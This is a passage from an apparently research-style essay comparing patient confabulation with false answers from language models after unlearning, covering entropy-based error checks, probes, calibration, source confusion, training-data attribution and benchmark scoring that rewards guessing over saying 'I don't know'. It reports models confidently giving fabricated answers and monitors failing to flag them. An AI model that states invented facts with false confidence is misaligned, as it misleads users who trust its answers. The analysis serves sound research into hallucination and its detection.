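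The probes performed inconsistently. The best reached 0.93 at detecting errors in the largest model, but another did worse than probes trained on shuffled labels can do by chance. Brzezinka regards the 0.93 as suggestive rather than established. There was little training data, with only 42 famous athletes per model and almost none that the smallest models got fully right.

An unlearned model may face the harder of these two tasks. If a removal method takes away the facts about a basketball player but leaves the name familiar, a false answer about the player is an error about a familiar subject, and a check that relies on unfamiliarity would miss it.

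Models seem to have some information that could help check an answer. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, then tested the models on people who were not in the training data. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer.

A model with no information about a person should give each answer a probability that matches how common it is. If 100 birthplaces are equally common, each should get 1%. Early in training, before the models had learned about any individual, their predictions matched this ideal. Once they began to learn individual facts, they also began to make confident false predictions about people they had never seen. Their confidence in these predictions was lower, on average, than in facts about people from the training data.

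The retain-only model that guessed "videographer" as the job of an unknown author's father gave that answer a probability of only about 30%. In five samples, the chance of getting "videographer" every time would be about 0.2%. Semantic entropy would therefore probably flag the answer, even though it is fluent and expresses no doubt.

Zucchet and colleagues found that models had lower confidence about people they had learned nothing about in training. However, this may not hold for people a model has unlearned, because unlearning involves further training, which can directly raise the probability of a false answer.

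### Certainty after removal

The earlier NATO example shows how this can mislead a check. The table below uses the same made-up probabilities and treats each answer as one option. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. The formula is the same as for semantic entropy, but applied to the model's probabilities.

| | Before | Brussels deleted, the rest rescaled | Gradient ascent until Brussels reaches 1% |
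|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | Brussels (90%) | London (40%) | London (79%) |
| Entropy | 0.7 bits | 1.9 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Chance that five sampled answers agree | 59% | 1% | 31% |

Deleting Brussels almost triples the entropy, so a check that rejects answers with entropy above 1.5 bits would stop "London", but after gradient ascent it would let "London" through. Further training would make London still more probable, until the model was more certain of this false answer than it had been of the true one. Sampling five answers and comparing them would not help much, because they would usually agree.

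Measurements on real models support this. Gu and colleagues found that after gradient ascent or its gentler variant, NPO, the first token of answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology had extremely low entropy. A monitor based on entropy would therefore rate the model as certain about a subject it had supposedly forgotten. This resembles the treatment researchers' proposal that no competing answer arises in patients, so nothing prompts them to check.

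The result covers only the first token, which was the letter of an option. These models had developed a preference for the letter E, so their certainty was about the format at least as much as the biology. In a written answer, the first token is often "The" or the person's name, and its entropy carries little information about the fact that comes later. Researchers would need to measure entropy where the answer states the birthplace or the date, which is also where Orgad and colleagues found most of the information about errors.

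Gu and colleagues compared the ten highest token scores under each removal method. Gradient-ascent methods gave very high scores to a few tokens, while the scores after RMU were lower and closer to the original model's. RMU is therefore less likely to produce false certainty, but the comparison doesn't show that it makes a model less certain than it was before the removal. A check is useful only if the model is less certain about forgotten subjects than about retained ones, and similar scores before and after the removal don't show that difference.

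Wei and colleagues measured confidence in individual facts before and after unlearning. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models whether a statement was true and calculated the entropy over "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" (from 0 to about 1.58 bits). For the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, entropy rose from 0.252 to 1.127 bits. The first value corresponds to a probability of about 96% on one answer and 4% on another. The second is higher than the 1 bit that an even split between two answers would give. In this case the model became uncertain, as a working check requires.

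The example can't show what the model would write if asked who created Brookfield Place, because judging a statement is a different task from producing an answer. A model that is unsure about the true architects could still confidently name false ones. The test also counts a fact as still known only if the model answers "Yes" with low entropy, so a confident "No" would count as forgetting even though it would be false.

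Entropy is a good guide only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual rate of correct answers. Wei and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

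Here $n$ is the total number of answers. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 60 are correct, the error is 0.3. The researchers reduced the error by temperature scaling, which divides all the token scores by the same number before applying softmax. This makes the model more or less confident without changing which answer ranks first. They chose the number using 370 true and 370 false statements, and afterwards confidence closely matched accuracy.

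Those statements were a general sample of facts, so the result doesn't show how well calibrated a model is on forgotten ones, where calibration could be very different. In the last column of the table, the model gives London 79% and is wrong every time, an error of 0.79. A temperature that works for general facts might not correct this, because unlearning may change confidence about the forgotten subjects far more than about others.

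### Does confabulation depend on the check?

The monitoring theories imply that how much a model confabulates should depend on whether it can still check its answers, as well as on how much knowledge it has lost. If two models have forgotten the same facts, the one that can still detect its false answers should confabulate less. A model that has forgotten many facts could even confabulate less than one that has forgotten only a few.

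There is good evidence from patients that spontaneous confabulation involves a failure of checking. Schnider's groups had similarly severe amnesia, and the repeated-picture task distinguished them, while memory scores and executive tests did not. The same task did not predict provoked confabulation, which is the closer comparison for language models. The treatment trial supports a broader role for checking, but it can't show whether checking or insight improved first.

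How much knowledge a model has lost doesn't reliably predict how often it will decline to answer. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, the Llama 3 model trained on "I don't know" replies kept nearly all its knowledge of the removed subject, yet it declined far more questions than the NPO model, which scored close to guessing. This doesn't show that the first model was better at checking its answers, because training had taught it those replies directly and NPO had damaged the other model in general.

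The Bielik models complicate the prediction, because their strong internal signal of unfamiliarity almost never stopped them from answering. A working check must therefore both detect the likely error and change the reply. Entropy measurements and probes test only for detection. The treatment researchers similarly propose that their patients had checking processes but did not use them.

A direct test would compare unlearned models that score equally badly on the forgotten facts and equally well on retained ones. Researchers would measure how well each model's semantic entropy and self-evaluation detect its own false answers about the forgotten subjects. For self-evaluation, they should mix in answers from another model, so that a habit of saying "yes" isn't mistaken for good judgement. If the theories apply to language models, the models that detect more of their errors should confabulate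 less.

An external check would test why a model confabulates. Researchers could sample five answers to each question and replace the model's answer with "I don't know" whenever the samples disagreed too much. This should stop many of the answers that a retain-only model invents, because they vary between samples. It should stop fewer after heavy gradient ascent if the model remains fluent and keeps giving the same false answer. In that case, the removal method would have destroyed the uncertainty that the check needs, and the model would have to relearn it or get it from another source.

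## Where the false details come from

A failed check explains why a false answer reaches the user, but not why the answer is London, or a family named Rivard. Clinical research suggests that patients build most of their false memories from real material. If models do something similar, their false answers should be partly predictable.

### Memories without a label of origin

People often remember something without remembering where it came from. An encyclopedia entry titled *Source Monitoring* gives the example of someone who can't tell whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, developed a framework that covers such slips, eyewitness testimony, and cases where people mistake fiction for fact.

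On this view, no memory contains a label stating its origin, so people infer the origin from what the memory is like. *Monitoring what is real* lists the clues they might use, such as time and place, sensory detail, meaning and emotion, and traces of the mental work of forming a thought. If someone remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, they may conclude they heard it on the radio. Memories of real events have more sensory and contextual detail on average than memories of imagined ones, which have more traces of thinking. Because these are only averages, people can mistake a vivid daydream for a real event.

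Confabulation could occur if brain damage leaves a memory with few clues to its origin, or if a patient accepts the first origin that seems plausible. Brewminate retells a case of Korsakoff's in which a woman described her trip to Finland but mixed in memories of the Crimea, saying that the people of Finland were Tatars who always ate lamb. This is source confusion, in which someone mistakes real content from one time or place for a memory of another.

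The framework describes her error well, but poor source monitoring is not enough to cause confabulation. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites a study by Johnson's own team, in which a confabulating patient was no worse at telling real events from imagined ones than patients with frontal damage who did not confabulate. The study included only one confabulating patient, but it suggests that source confusion supplies false material and that something else determines whether a patient reports it.

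### Routines reported as events

Most confabulations sound ordinary. The same paper, by Gianfranco Dalla Barba and Valentina La Corte, describes a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff syndrome whose doctor asked how her disease began. Her answer was odd only because of her age. She said that she'd had a bad sore throat and couldn't go to school, so her mother called the doctor.

Dalla Barba explains such answers through what he calls temporal consciousness, the awareness with which people remember their own past, orient themselves in the present and foresee their own future. He distinguishes it from impersonal knowledge, such as who the president is. Repeated events leave more stable traces in the brain than single ones. In a confabulating patient, the traces of single events are lost or inaccessible, but temporal consciousness still works on whatever traces remain. The patient therefore recalls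 a routine and experiences it as one particular event. For example, someone who has been in hospital for weeks may describe going to work when asked about yesterday.

*Confabulators mistake multiplicity for uniqueness* (Serra, La Corte and colleagues, 2014) tested this with a recognition task. Some items appeared once in the study phase and others four times. Confabulating patients mistook repeated items for ones they had seen only once, while other people with amnesia did not. Patients who made more of these errors also reported more routines as events on the Confabulation Battery described earlier.

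Dalla Barba's group calls these answers "habits confabulations". In *Confabulation in Alzheimer's disease and amnesia* (2010), which analysed 424 confabulations, they made up 42% of those from ten people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 62% of those from eight confabulating patients with amnesia. Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues (2016), in *A longitudinal study of confabulation*, gave the battery to 13 patients twice, about a year apart. The patients produced 471 confabulations the first time and 396 the second, and three raters sorted them by content. The table gives the average percentages, which don't quite add up to 100:

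| Type | Content | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | A routine reported as a particular event or, for general knowledge, a well-known public event | 37% | 36% |
| Misplacement | A true event or fact moved to the wrong time or place | 19% | 19% |
| Memory confusion | A mix-up with a related event or another family member | 18% | 20% |
| Memory fabrication | A plausible memory with no recognisable link to real events | 18% | 20% |
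| Other | Bizarre content, or public events retold as personal ones | Under 2% | Under 2% |

About three quarters of the answers therefore had a recognisable link to something real. The share of pure invention may be smaller than the figure in the fabrication row, because raters can only recognise a link to an event they know about. Schnider holds that the stories of patients with damage around the orbitofrontal cortex *always* contain elements of true events.

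The answers were also fairly stable. Patients who had confabulated on a question did so again a year later 44.7% of the time, although only about 18% of all answers on the second test were confabulations. In 72.9% of these repeated cases the type was the same, compared with about a quarter if the types had been unrelated. Some of this stability must come from the questions, since almost anyone asked about yesterday tends to describe a routine. But both differences are large, and Dalla Barba and colleagues reasonably conclude that patients don't confabulate at random.

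Their finding about content doesn't depend on their theory of consciousness. They mention a patient of Burgess and McNeil who also replaced particular events with routines. Burgess and McNeil attributed this to poor executive function.

Applying these percentages to models requires more care. Dalla Barba's patients confabulated more about their own lives than about general knowledge. *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient who confabulated only about his own life. Researchers mostly test unlearned models on other people's lives, which is general knowledge. In these tests, the closest equivalent of a habit is therefore a well-known fact that comes up in place of the right one.

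### Wishes and moods

Another proposal is that patients confabulate what they would like to be true. Conway and Tacchi suggested in 1996 that false memories improve on the patient's real circumstances, and Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues developed the idea. *Confabulation* (Fotopoulou, Conway and Solms, 2007) tested it with a recognition experiment that compared confabulating and non-confabulating people with amnesia on pleasant and unpleasant memories from different periods.

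*No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* cites two further studies that found a positive bias in what patients falsely recall or recognise. In one, from 2008, patients in a more depressed mood produced more positive confabulations, as one would expect if the false memories comforted them. In *The role of personal biases in the explanation of confabulation*, Metcalf, Langdon and Coltheart compared six patients' false statements with their actual situations and also found a general bias.

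Old habits could produce much of this bias without any wish. Recovering from a brain injury in hospital is unpleasant, and almost any routine from before the injury would be better. Comparing confabulations with the patient's actual situation therefore can't show whether they come from a wish or an old habit.

Other results don't fit a general preference for pleasant memories. In *Confabulations are emotionally charged, but not always for the best* (Bajo, Fleminger and Kopelman, 2010), two judges rated statements by 24 patients with memory disorders as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. The confabulations were emotional more often than the true memories, and they included both pleasant and unpleasant ones. The tone of both true and false memories tended to match the patient's current mood, which is the opposite of what the 2008 study found. *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and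 colleagues, 2012) describes a patient who believed he had to arrange a funeral for his wife and daughter, who were alive and regularly visited him.

Nahum and colleagues also tested the older idea that patients answer to hide a gap in memory. They asked 15 questions about things that don't exist, such as "Where is Bleumont?" Patients who invented more answers also confabulated more on a questionnaire like the Confabulation Battery. This qualifies the earlier finding, from patients who act on their false beliefs, that confabulating patients do not generally fill gaps. But only 5 of the 25 patients who took the test invented any answer, so the association depends on very few people.

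Schnider suggests, as a compromise, that motives may explain what patients' false ideas are about and why patients talk about them, but not why some patients lose track of reality. This seems the most defensible view because it allows for false ideas about funerals as well as wishful ones.

Language models' answers can also have a positive bias, even though models have no illness to compensate for. Most of the smallest Bielik model's errors about famous athletes were achievements the athletes never had. Texts about athletes largely describe achievements, so a model trained on them will probably invent more of them. A similar explanation could apply to patients if their intact memories are mostly pleasant.

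### Why a model cannot look up where it learned a fact

Models also lack labels of origin, for a reason that is easy to see in the mathematics of training. In its simplest form, training starts from random weights $\theta_0$ and makes a long series of small adjustments:

$$\theta_T=\theta_0-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\,g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient computed from the texts in batch $t$, and $\eta_t$ is the step size. When training ends, the model keeps only the total, $\theta_T$. Many different series of adjustments would give the same total, just as different deposits can add up to the same bank balance. So a model that correctly states that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings has no record of the page it learned this from.

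People use several kinds of clues to judge where a memory came from, but a model trained on text has mainly the meaning of the content. It can infer that a fact about a school for wizards comes from fiction, but it has no memory of reading the book. If a user asks where it learned something, it generates the answer the same way it generates any other, so the source it names may also be plausible but false.

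Researchers can try to trace a fact from outside. The most direct way is to train the model again without a certain text and see which answers change. A retain-only model is exactly this experiment for a whole forget set, but repeating it for every document would cost far too much. Methods of training-data attribution use cheaper estimates. For a small enough step, training on a text $z$ changes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on an answer $a$ by roughly

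$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(a)\approx-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(a)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the text lowers the loss on the answer, making the answer more likely. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives an estimate of how much the text contributed. For a confabulated answer, such estimates could help show whether "London" came from texts about writers with Belgian names or from the huge number of texts that mention London. The calculation requires the training data and copies of the model saved during training, which outsiders rarely have.

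### Frequent answers and related answers

The research on patients predicts that a model's false answers will consist of material that is still intact, was frequent in training and is related to the question. The earlier softmax calculation predicts something very similar, because suppressing the true answer shifts probability to alternatives that were already likely. Confirming the prediction would therefore show only that the false answers aren't random, not that models confabulate for the same reasons as patients.

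It is more informative to ask how frequency and relatedness combine. For a clue $c$, such as a surname, the probability of an answer $a$ is

$$P(a\mid c)\propto P(a)\,P(c\mid a)$$

The first factor on the right is how common the answer is in general, and the second is how well the clue fits it. As a made-up example, suppose biographies name London as a birthplace 20 times as often as Ghent, but people born in Ghent are 100 times as likely as people born in London to have the surname Desmet. Someone who knew only Evelyn Desmet's surname should then favor Ghent by five to one. A model that processed the name too poorly to use the surname should favor London by 20 to one.

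Only some of the false details in earlier sections are related to the question. New York is a very common birthplace but has nothing to do with Benedetto Varchi, a scholar in sixteenth-century Florence. The model that had forgotten an author born in Kuwait City called the author Fatima Al-Sabah, and Al-Sabah is the name of Kuwait's ruling family. That answer is well known and closely related to the question, much like a habits confabulation about general knowledge.

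If this reasoning is right, methods that disrupt how a model processes a name should produce more generic false answers than methods that don't. ULD's answer that Desmet was born in London looks like an exception, since ULD doesn't change the original model. Its helper model may have learned to associate Desmet with Belgium in general, in which case subtracting the helper's scores would have lowered the scores for Ghent along with Brussels.

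Different models can also favour the same false answers. Cho and colleagues trained retain-only models on the same data from different random starting points. When asked about an unknown author's father, the models favoured several of the same professions, so the answers probably came from the training data.

### Well-connected facts before and after removal

If false answers draw on related material, a fact's connections to other facts should affect what happens when a method removes it. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025, revised 2026) tested a version of this idea using two networks, one built from the seven Harry Potter novels and the other from Wikipedia articles about US senators of 2000 to 2010. Two names are linked if they appear together in the text. The Harry Potter network has 1,296 names and other items and 35,922 links, and the senators' network has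 1,550 items and 53,835 links.

They then applied two removal methods to four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. One was Eldan and Russinovich's training on substitute answers, and the other was gradient ascent with a retain loss. They gave the original and treated models 300 prompts per subject area, each in four wordings. Other language models scored the 28,800 responses.

Their main measure of how connected a prompt $x$ is adds up the names in it:

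$$S(x)=\sum_{n\in N_x}\text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,h(n)}$$

$N_x$ is the set of names in the prompt, $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the name $n$ appears in it, and $h(n)$ is the number of links between $n$ and the nearest name on a list of central figures. If a question mentions Harry Potter and a character one link away from him once each, its score is $1+0.85=1.85$.

Before removal, the models recalled better-connected facts more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Training on substitutes lowered the correlations to 0.16 to 0.33, while gradient ascent made them negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, for every model in both subject areas. Shah and colleagues suggest that training on substitutes leaves the routes to a fact intact and only overrides the answer. Well-connected facts share many weights with other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly and damages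 these facts the most.

The reversal is consistent but small. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in recall. The score also reflects the wording of the prompt more than the fact itself. Items in the Harry Potter network average about 55 links, so most names are probably only a step or two from a central figure, and the score will mainly depend on how many names the prompt contains. A prompt with more names also gives the model more clues.

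To find out whether connections cause the difference, Shah and colleagues rewrote prompts to raise or lower their scores. Raising the scores of poorly connected prompts increased recall from 0.11 to 0.69 after training on substitutes, but reduced it from 0.13 to 0.04 after gradient ascent. Lowering the scores of well-connected prompts reduced recall from 0.74 to 0.12 after training on substitutes, but increased it from 0.37 to 0.62 after gradient ascent.

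These changes are in the predicted directions, but the starting values are the reverse of what the negative correlation implies. After gradient ascent and before any rewriting, the models recalled the well-connected prompts more often than the poorly connected ones (0.37 against 0.13). The rewriting also added details, both true and false, that the original prompts left out, so the two versions don't test quite the same knowledge. In one example, "the bill" that Ted Kennedy voted against became the 2003 Medicare act, and the new version listed three senators as voting with him, although one of them, Paul Wellstone, had died in 2002.

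Shah and colleagues also used a regression to estimate when models fabricate. Each extra unit of the score multiplied the odds of a "hallucinated" response by about 0.42 before removal and 0.79 after training on substitutes, but by 1.78 after gradient ascent. They conclude that the facts most likely to be lost under gradient ascent are also the ones models are most likely to fabricate answers about.

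However, those odds hold only if three other measures of connection stay the same. These measures correlate with the main score at 0.97 or higher, so in practice all four rise together. Each of the other three is associated with fewer hallucinations, so better-connected prompts may not lead to more fabrication overall. There is stronger evidence that gradient ascent weakens the protection connections normally give than that it makes connections harmful.

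It is also unclear what counted as a hallucination. The paper defines it as fabricated content, text unrelated to the subject, or incoherence, and puts plausible but incorrect information in a separate "non-factual" category. A false birthplace such as London would then be non-factual. But the instructions to the scoring models describe "hallucinated" as fabricated or false and "non-factual" as subjective or unverifiable, which would make London a hallucination. The published figures don't show which category such plausible falsehoods were put in, so they can't be used to measure how often the models confabulated.

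The results suggest a limit to the comparison with patients. Dalla Barba's patients could draw on routines that their injuries had spared. If gradient ascent does the most damage where facts share many weights, it may also damage the related material a model would use to construct a plausible false answer. Some of the extra "hallucinations" could then be garbled text. Gentler methods should leave more of that material intact, so the models' false answers should look more like those of patients.

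### Sorting wrong answers by their origin

Testing the prediction properly means looking at what the false answers contain as well as how often they occur. Researchers could adapt the categories that Dalla Barba's group used. For a question about where Evelyn Desmet was born, to which the correct answer is Brussels, hypothetical examples would be:

| Type in patients | Equivalent in a model | Example of a false answer |
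|---|---|---|
| Habit | A very common answer to this kind of question | London |
| Misplacement | A true fact about the same person, given for the wrong question | The city where Desmet went to university |
| Memory confusion | A true fact about a related person | The birthplace of another Belgian author |
| Memory fabrication | An answer with no traceable origin | A town that doesn't exist |

Researchers would need a model with public training data to count how often each false answer occurs there and in what context. They could then reassign each false birthplace to a different person, which would leave the frequency of every answer unchanged. If the original false birthplaces fit their people better than the reassigned ones, for example by being in the right country more often, the model used related material. If not, frequency alone could explain the false answers.

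Running the same comparison on a retain-only model would show what removal adds. That model can base its answers only on her name and general patterns, whereas an unlearned model might still have other facts about her. If the unlearned model gives her university city as her birthplace far more often than the retain-only model does, the false answer comes from knowledge that removal left behind.

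## Deciding whether to answer or to say "I don't know"

A model whose best candidate for Evelyn Desmet's birthplace is London could still reply "I don't know." It answers "London" only if its confidence in that candidate reaches a required level, which psychologists call the response criterion. Raising the criterion would stop many of a model's false answers if it confabulates because the criterion is low, but would do little if it confabulates because it is wrongly confident.

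### How people decide what to report

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, proposed a simple model of this decision. A person searches memory for the best candidate answer and assesses the probability $P_a$ that it is correct. They report the answer if that probability reaches the criterion $P_{rc}$:

$$P_a \geq P_{rc}$$

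People withhold an answer when their confidence in it falls below a criterion. That criterion depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one, so a witness under oath should set it higher than a player in a pub quiz.

Raising the criterion affects accuracy and quantity differently. If a witness correctly names three of the five people at a scene, and no one else, quantity is 60% and accuracy is 100%. If the witness adds a wrong fourth name, quantity stays at 60% but accuracy falls to 75%.

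Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person who uses 11 levels of confidence, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, equally often. With ten questions at each level and perfect calibration, the arithmetic is:

| Criterion | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Accuracy if confidence is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 55 | 55 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 40 | 34 | 6 | 85% | 50% |
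| 0.9 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 95% | 50% |

Lowering the criterion from 0.9 to 0.5 adds 26 right answers and 14 wrong ones. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0 adds 10 right answers and 40 wrong ones. In the last column, half the answers at every confidence level are right, so a strict criterion discards right and wrong answers in equal numbers. The person answers less often but no more accurately.

People raise their criterion for answering when the penalty for a wrong answer is larger. Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students a general-knowledge test twice. The first time, students had to answer every question and rate their confidence. The second time, they could skip questions. They won one shekel for each right answer, and lost either one shekel or ten for each wrong answer, depending on their group. The estimated criterion averaged 0.61 with the small penalty and 0.84 with the large one, and the model predicted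 92% of the decisions to answer or skip. Among students who had to produce their own answers, accuracy was 47% when they had to answer everything, 76% with the small penalty and 88% with the large one.

A second experiment, with 30 students, included deceptive questions such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. The students applied nearly the same criterion to ordinary and deceptive questions (0.68 and 0.63), but of the answers they chose to give, 75% were right on the ordinary questions and only 21% on the deceptive ones. They won one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, so they gained an average of 0.50 shekels per ordinary question answered and lost 0.58 per deceptive one. The greater difficulty of the deceptive questions doesn't explain the gap, because accuracy still reached 63% on a mix of ordinary and very difficult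 questions that was just as hard overall.

Unlearning could turn an ordinary question into a deceptive one. In the earlier NATO example, the model would answer "London" after gradient ascent even with a criterion of 0.75.

### Do patients fill gaps in their memory?

The oldest explanation of confabulation is in effect a claim about the criterion for answering. Bonhoeffer's term "confabulation of embarrassment" suggests that the patient notices a gap in memory and makes something up to avoid admitting it. Such a patient would have little confidence in the answer but give it anyway.

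Patients might fill gaps without being embarrassed, though. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, whose memory is impaired by frontal damage. He correctly says that he is married and has four children, but he says his 30-year marriage has lasted four months. Asked how he could have four children after four months, he replies that they are adopted, which is also false. The paper interprets his answers as plausible guesses that fill gaps in his knowledge, but it also considers them sincere. His case therefore supports the idea that patients fill gaps, but not that they do it to save face.

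Many confabulating patients say they don't know when asked what they did on an arbitrary date decades ago, which hardly anyone remembers, although they may give a false account of what they did yesterday. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* gives the example "What did you do on March 13, 1985?" If patients invented something whenever they found a gap in their memory, they should invent an answer to this question too.

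The Confabulation Battery has 15 questions in each of 11 areas, including the patient's past, present situation and plans, and general knowledge. In two of the areas, one personal and one general, the right reply to every question is "I don't know". Across several studies, 20 patients with different brain injuries confabulated about their past, present and future on the battery.

Belli and colleagues gave the battery to the 77-year-old woman who described journeys she had never made. She confabulated on five questions, three about her own past and two about general knowledge, but said "I don't know" to all 30 unanswerable ones. This is weak evidence on its own because she confabulated on so few questions, but it fits Schnider's earlier results with questions about things that don't exist.

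Schnider accepts that gap-filling explains some momentary confabulations, which are false statements made in conversation, but found no association between gap-filling and the false ideas that patients act on. The gap-filling theory also roughly fits the few patients who invent answers to impossible questions, such as M.L., who said that Baudelaire's sister was a tailor.

For most confabulating patients, misplaced confidence seems a better explanation than a low criterion. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports that they feel strongly that they are right and resist correction. Like the students who were sure about Sydney, they may have a normal criterion that a false memory easily passes. A question about March 13, 1985 brings no such memory to mind, so they admit that they don't know. This explanation is still an inference, and testing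 it would require patients to rate their confidence in every answer, as the students did.

### Why guessing pays for a model

Some language models fit the gap-filling theory better than most patients do. Bielik, for example, answered questions about invented athletes. Models have no obvious equivalent of embarrassment, but their training can reward them for answering when they should abstain.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

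*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces hallucination partly to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't memorized. The paper's analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a newly pretrained model should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that models that predict text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Neither result means that a finished chat model has to confabulate. OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

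Later training doesn't reliably teach models when to say "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests that developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but the response could still score lower than a fairly good answer containing false details.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each can reliably answer 60 of them and has a 20% chance of guessing correctly on each of the other 40. The first model abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and, on average, scores 68 and gives 32 false answers. A developer who looked only at the scores would prefer the second model.

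A penalty for errors changes which model does better. Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for an error, where $t$ is a threshold stated in the question. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when $p>t$. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 and 0.9 means 9. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1 point, the model that abstains still scores 60, but the one that guesses drops to $68-32=36$.

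By the same formula, the best criterion for the students was 0.50 when an error cost one shekel and about 0.91 when it cost ten. Their actual criteria were 0.61 and 0.84, so they were slightly too cautious with the small penalty and not cautious enough with the large one.

One objection to this theory is that a model doesn't calculate its expected benchmark score before it replies. Grading can influence its answers only through the way developers train and select models. Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and don't report an experiment that changes only the grading. Their argument is most convincing when developers use right-or-wrong scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another way training can encourage confident answers. Many developers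 train models on human ratings, and people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hesitant one, so a model can learn to sound confident even if no benchmark rewards guessing.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the main benchmarks have to change, because a few added tests that penalize false answers can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. They also argue that giving models access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because benchmarks still reward guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

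Another difficulty is choosing the threshold. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error could do, but that differs between a pub quiz and a medical question. Kalai and colleagues accept that any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so they propose stating it openly, which would let one model adapt to every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, developers have to guess how to balance errors against abstentions, and no single balance suits every use. Kalai and colleagues also admit that marking answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" is crude. A model that knows only that someone's birthday is in autumn, for example, should be able to say so.

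### Do models follow a threshold?

The proposal assumes that models can compare their confidence with a threshold. At least one model appears to have something like a response criterion. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured Gemma 27B's confidence in its answers and then allowed it to abstain, without telling it how confident it had to be. The model tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. By the formula above, that criterion is best when the penalty for an error is about 0.63 points, so the model accepts more risk than a penalty of 1 point would justify.

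The boundary was gradual, so the model answered only modestly more often when its confidence was slightly above 39% than when it was slightly below. When the researchers did give Gemma a threshold, its decision to answer depended too little on its confidence. A rise of one percentage point in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether stating a threshold works more generally. The main experiments used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from different stages of training. Moon used an equivalent scoring rule, in which abstaining earns $t$ points, a correct answer earns 1 and an error earns 0. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 versions would have scored higher by always abstaining.

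The wording of the prompt mattered much more than the threshold. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. On up to 40% of the questions, a model made contradictory decisions at different thresholds, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

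The models had trouble deciding whether to answer even when they were told how likely they were to be right. Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct (for example, 70%) and the scoring rule, then asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1, the models averaged 0.037. Poor confidence estimates therefore can't fully explain the problem.

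The 91% abstention rate shows that a model can abstain, but not that it abstains on the right questions. When the models had to answer every question, they got between 35% and 61% right, so a model that abstains on nine questions in ten withholds many correct answers.

Larger models seem to do somewhat better. Moon cites a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

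Abstention rates also differ greatly among small models. With a stated threshold of 0.75 and no extra line about the format of the reply, versions of OLMo 3 abstained on 48% to 70% of Moon's questions, while versions of Tulu 3 abstained on only 5% or 6%. These rates, published in November 2026, are weak evidence about the best commercial models of the time, which are far larger.

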